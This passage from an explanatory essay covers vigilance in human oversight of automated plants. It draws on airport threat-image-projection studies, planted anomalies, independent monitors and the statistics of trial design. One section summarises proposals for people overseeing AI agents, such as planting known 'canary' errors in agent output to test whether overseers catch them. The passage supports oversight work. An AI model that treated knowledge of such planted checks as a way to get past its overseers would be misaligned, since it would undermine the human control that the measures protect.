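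Airports use the method on a large scale. Threat image projection inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without the planted item; otherwise, staff search the bag.

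Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They calculated reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups, took about 100 tests per screener. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as ordering retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 tests per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, because screeners' scores had risen and become harder to tell apart.

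The researchers then compared these scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79 percent of the items. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about one and a half times the odds of catching an item, which would mean a detection rate of about 85 percent instead of 79. Scores on planted images therefore predict detection of real items, but they overstate it, since screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of smuggled items.

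Part of the reason may be that some planted images look fake. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger also warn, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. Familiarity may raise scores too. The average hit rate at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognize the images. They advise airports to replace the easiest images once the average approaches 90 percent. Hofer and Schwaninger's earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommends a large library of representative items. If a control room rotated through the same five planted faults, the test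 would soon measure whether operators remembered them.

Planted anomalies can't raise prevalence as much in a control room as in an airport. The operator imagined earlier checks 1,920 readings a shift, so matching the airport's rate of 2.9 percent would take 56 planted anomalies a shift. One a shift is more realistic. Anomalies would then be 50 times more common than without planting, but still about 56 times rarer than at the airport. The main benefit in a plant would therefore be measurement. Engineers could vary the size and timing of the planted faults to estimate how often operators detect each kind of fault by day and by night. They could also count false reports, which the airport's data did not include.

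Frequent tests may lead operators to dismiss real faults as tests. If an operator sees one planted anomaly per shift and one real fault every fifty shifts, about 98 percent of the anomalies on the screen will be tests. An operator who assumes that every anomaly is a test will then nearly always be right. The airport's procedure offers some protection because the screener must report an anomaly before learning whether it is a test. A plant could do the same and treat every report as real until the system confirms a test. Buser and colleagues warn of a related mistake, in which a screener learns that a bag contains no test image and wrongly concludes that the bag is safe.

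Inserting false data in a running plant is also riskier than altering a picture of a bag. A fake leak must change the valve position, the two flows and their recent history consistently, or a careful operator will recognize it as fake. The false values must never reach the AI controller, the alarms or the shutdown system. They must disappear as soon as a real alarm sounds, and operators must be told that an anomaly is a test before they move a valve in response. Some plants and regulators will reasonably refuse these risks. They can use simulators instead, or have a technician slightly offset a non-critical sensor, which is closer to the airport's covert tests.

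### Reducing the need to watch

An alarm can be set to sound when a controller is making unusually large corrections to hold a value. In the earlier example of a hidden leak, the low-level alarm sounds only after nearly 1,500 cubic metres have escaped. An alarm on the feed flow, set at 60 cubic metres an hour, would sound after ten hours, when 50 cubic metres have escaped.

The flow alarm's drawback is that it can sound when there is no leak. Suppose weather and production make the normal flow vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 4, and the alarm checks the flow once an hour. If the hourly readings are independent, a limit of 60 produces about 54 false alarms a year, or 270 for every real leak if leaks occur once in five years. Operators would soon ignore the alarm. A limit of 65 produces fewer than one false alarm a year, and the alarm would sound 15 hours into a leak, after about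 110 cubic metres had escaped. Comparing inflow with outflow would allow a tighter limit, because a change in production affects both.

Independent automatic monitors extend this idea to more faults. A separate program could compare flows, flag readings that have stopped changing or estimate the product's quality. It should use different sensors and assumptions from the controller's, because a drifting thermometer would otherwise cause errors in both.

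Such a monitor may also lead operators to check less. Suppose an operator alone catches 60 percent of silent faults. After a monitor is installed that catches 90 percent of the faults it covers, the operator relies on it and catches only 20 percent of silent faults, whether or not the monitor covers them. Together they catch 92 percent of the covered faults but only 20 percent of the rest. They catch more silent faults than the operator did alone only if the monitor covers more than about 56 percent of them. Since designers can cover only the faults they have thought of, engineers should check this share against the plant's fault list before installing a monitor.

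Other devices monitor the operator. Some require a button press every few minutes, and cameras can detect closed eyes or that the operator hasn't looked at the main screen for an hour. These devices check whether operators are awake and where they are looking, and one that wakes someone at 04:30 might prevent a miss. But people can press a button without thinking, just as they can look at a valve and not notice a fault. A camera that wrongly flagged one minute in a hundred would interrupt the operator about seven times in a twelve-hour shift.

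Operators also have good reason to object to surveillance. If a record of closed eyes leads to a fine, they will cover the camera or stop admitting that they are tired. A device that alerts the operator first, and a colleague only if the operator doesn't respond, needs to store very little data. To improve rosters, managers can use totals for the whole control room instead of a file on each person.

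### Proposals for people who oversee AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend many of the same remedies for people overseeing AI agents, mostly programs that write code or carry out office tasks. They argue that overseeing these systems wears away the attention and skill the job requires. Their proposals include enforced breaks, rotation between AI-assisted and unassisted work, regular practice without AI, and "canaries", known errors that an organisation plants in the agent's output to see whether the person catches them. A missed canary could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining.

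The researchers did not test the proposals in this position paper. They drew the proposals from earlier research on automation, attention and interface design, and marked some as new. They also acknowledge that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people treat it as a target. An example would be airport screeners' scores rising as they get to know the images.

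One missed canary, or planted error, is weak evidence of degraded judgement, though Mitchell and colleagues call it direct evidence. Suppose an operator's attention has declined a fifth of the time, and they catch 60 percent of planted errors then and 80 percent otherwise. After one miss, the chance that their attention has declined is only one in three. After two misses in a row during the same spell, it is one in two. A break disrupts little, so a plant might offer one after a single miss, but mandatory retraining at that point would usually penalize operators whose attention had not declined.

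Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking how quickly people approve an agent's actions and how often they disagree. This would have suited the first stage of the ENEOS project, when operators reviewed each recommendation, but once the controller moves the valves itself, there are no approvals to time. Breaks, practice without the AI and planted errors still apply. For breaks and practice, the older experiments described above are better evidence than the position paper.

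### Designing a trial

Because the evidence comes mostly from students and trainees at simple displays, a plant that buys an expensive remedy should test it on its own operators. Suppose managers want to know whether half-hourly rounds raise detection of silent faults from 60 to 80 percent. They could compare operators with and without the rounds and count how many planted anomalies each group reports while there would still be time to act. The number of anomalies needed in each group is:

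n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p is their average. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference when none exists to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of finding the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.6 and 0.8, the square-root terms come to 1.27 and 0.53. The square of their sum is 3.25, and dividing by 0.04 gives 82 anomalies in each group, after rounding up. Distinguishing 60 percent from 70 percent would take 356 anomalies in each group.

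The formula assumes that results are independent, but results from the same operator are correlated. If each operator contributes m results, the required total grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two results from the same person. As a rough guide, the airport study's reliability of 0.7 from 100 tests implies a ρ of about 0.023. Plant operators may differ more from one another than trained screeners do, so the table also uses 0.1.

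| Correlation between one operator's results | 5 operators in each group | 16 operators in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.023 | 26 anomalies each, 130 in total | 6 each, 96 in total |
| 0.1 | No number is enough | 10 each, 160 in total |

If results from the same operator have a correlation of 0.1, five operators can never provide more information than 50 independent results, however many anomalies each one sees. A small plant can avoid this limit by having the same operators work both with and without the rounds, in random order, so that stable differences between people cancel out. This suits rounds and breaks, whose effects probably fade quickly, but not training, because operators keep what they have learned when they switch back.

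Managers should plan the timing and scoring of the anomalies as carefully as their number. At one anomaly per shift, 164 anomalies would take 82 days on a console with two shifts a day, but operators would soon expect one every shift. Planting one in half the shifts, chosen at random, would take about 164 days and leave shifts without one in which to count false reports. Managers should decide beforehand how long an operator has to report each anomaly, or they may be tempted to count late reports as catches. They should also spread the anomalies evenly between day and night in both groups, because a remedy tried mostly in daytime will look better than it is.

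The planted anomalies may make operators more alert, with or without the rounds. The trial can then show that rounds help operators who expect tests, but overstate how well they would do without tests. Detection may also fall once the tests stop, as it did among Bergum and Lehr's trainees when the payments ended. A plant that accepts an AI controller based on such a trial should keep planting a few anomalies for as long as it relies on the result.
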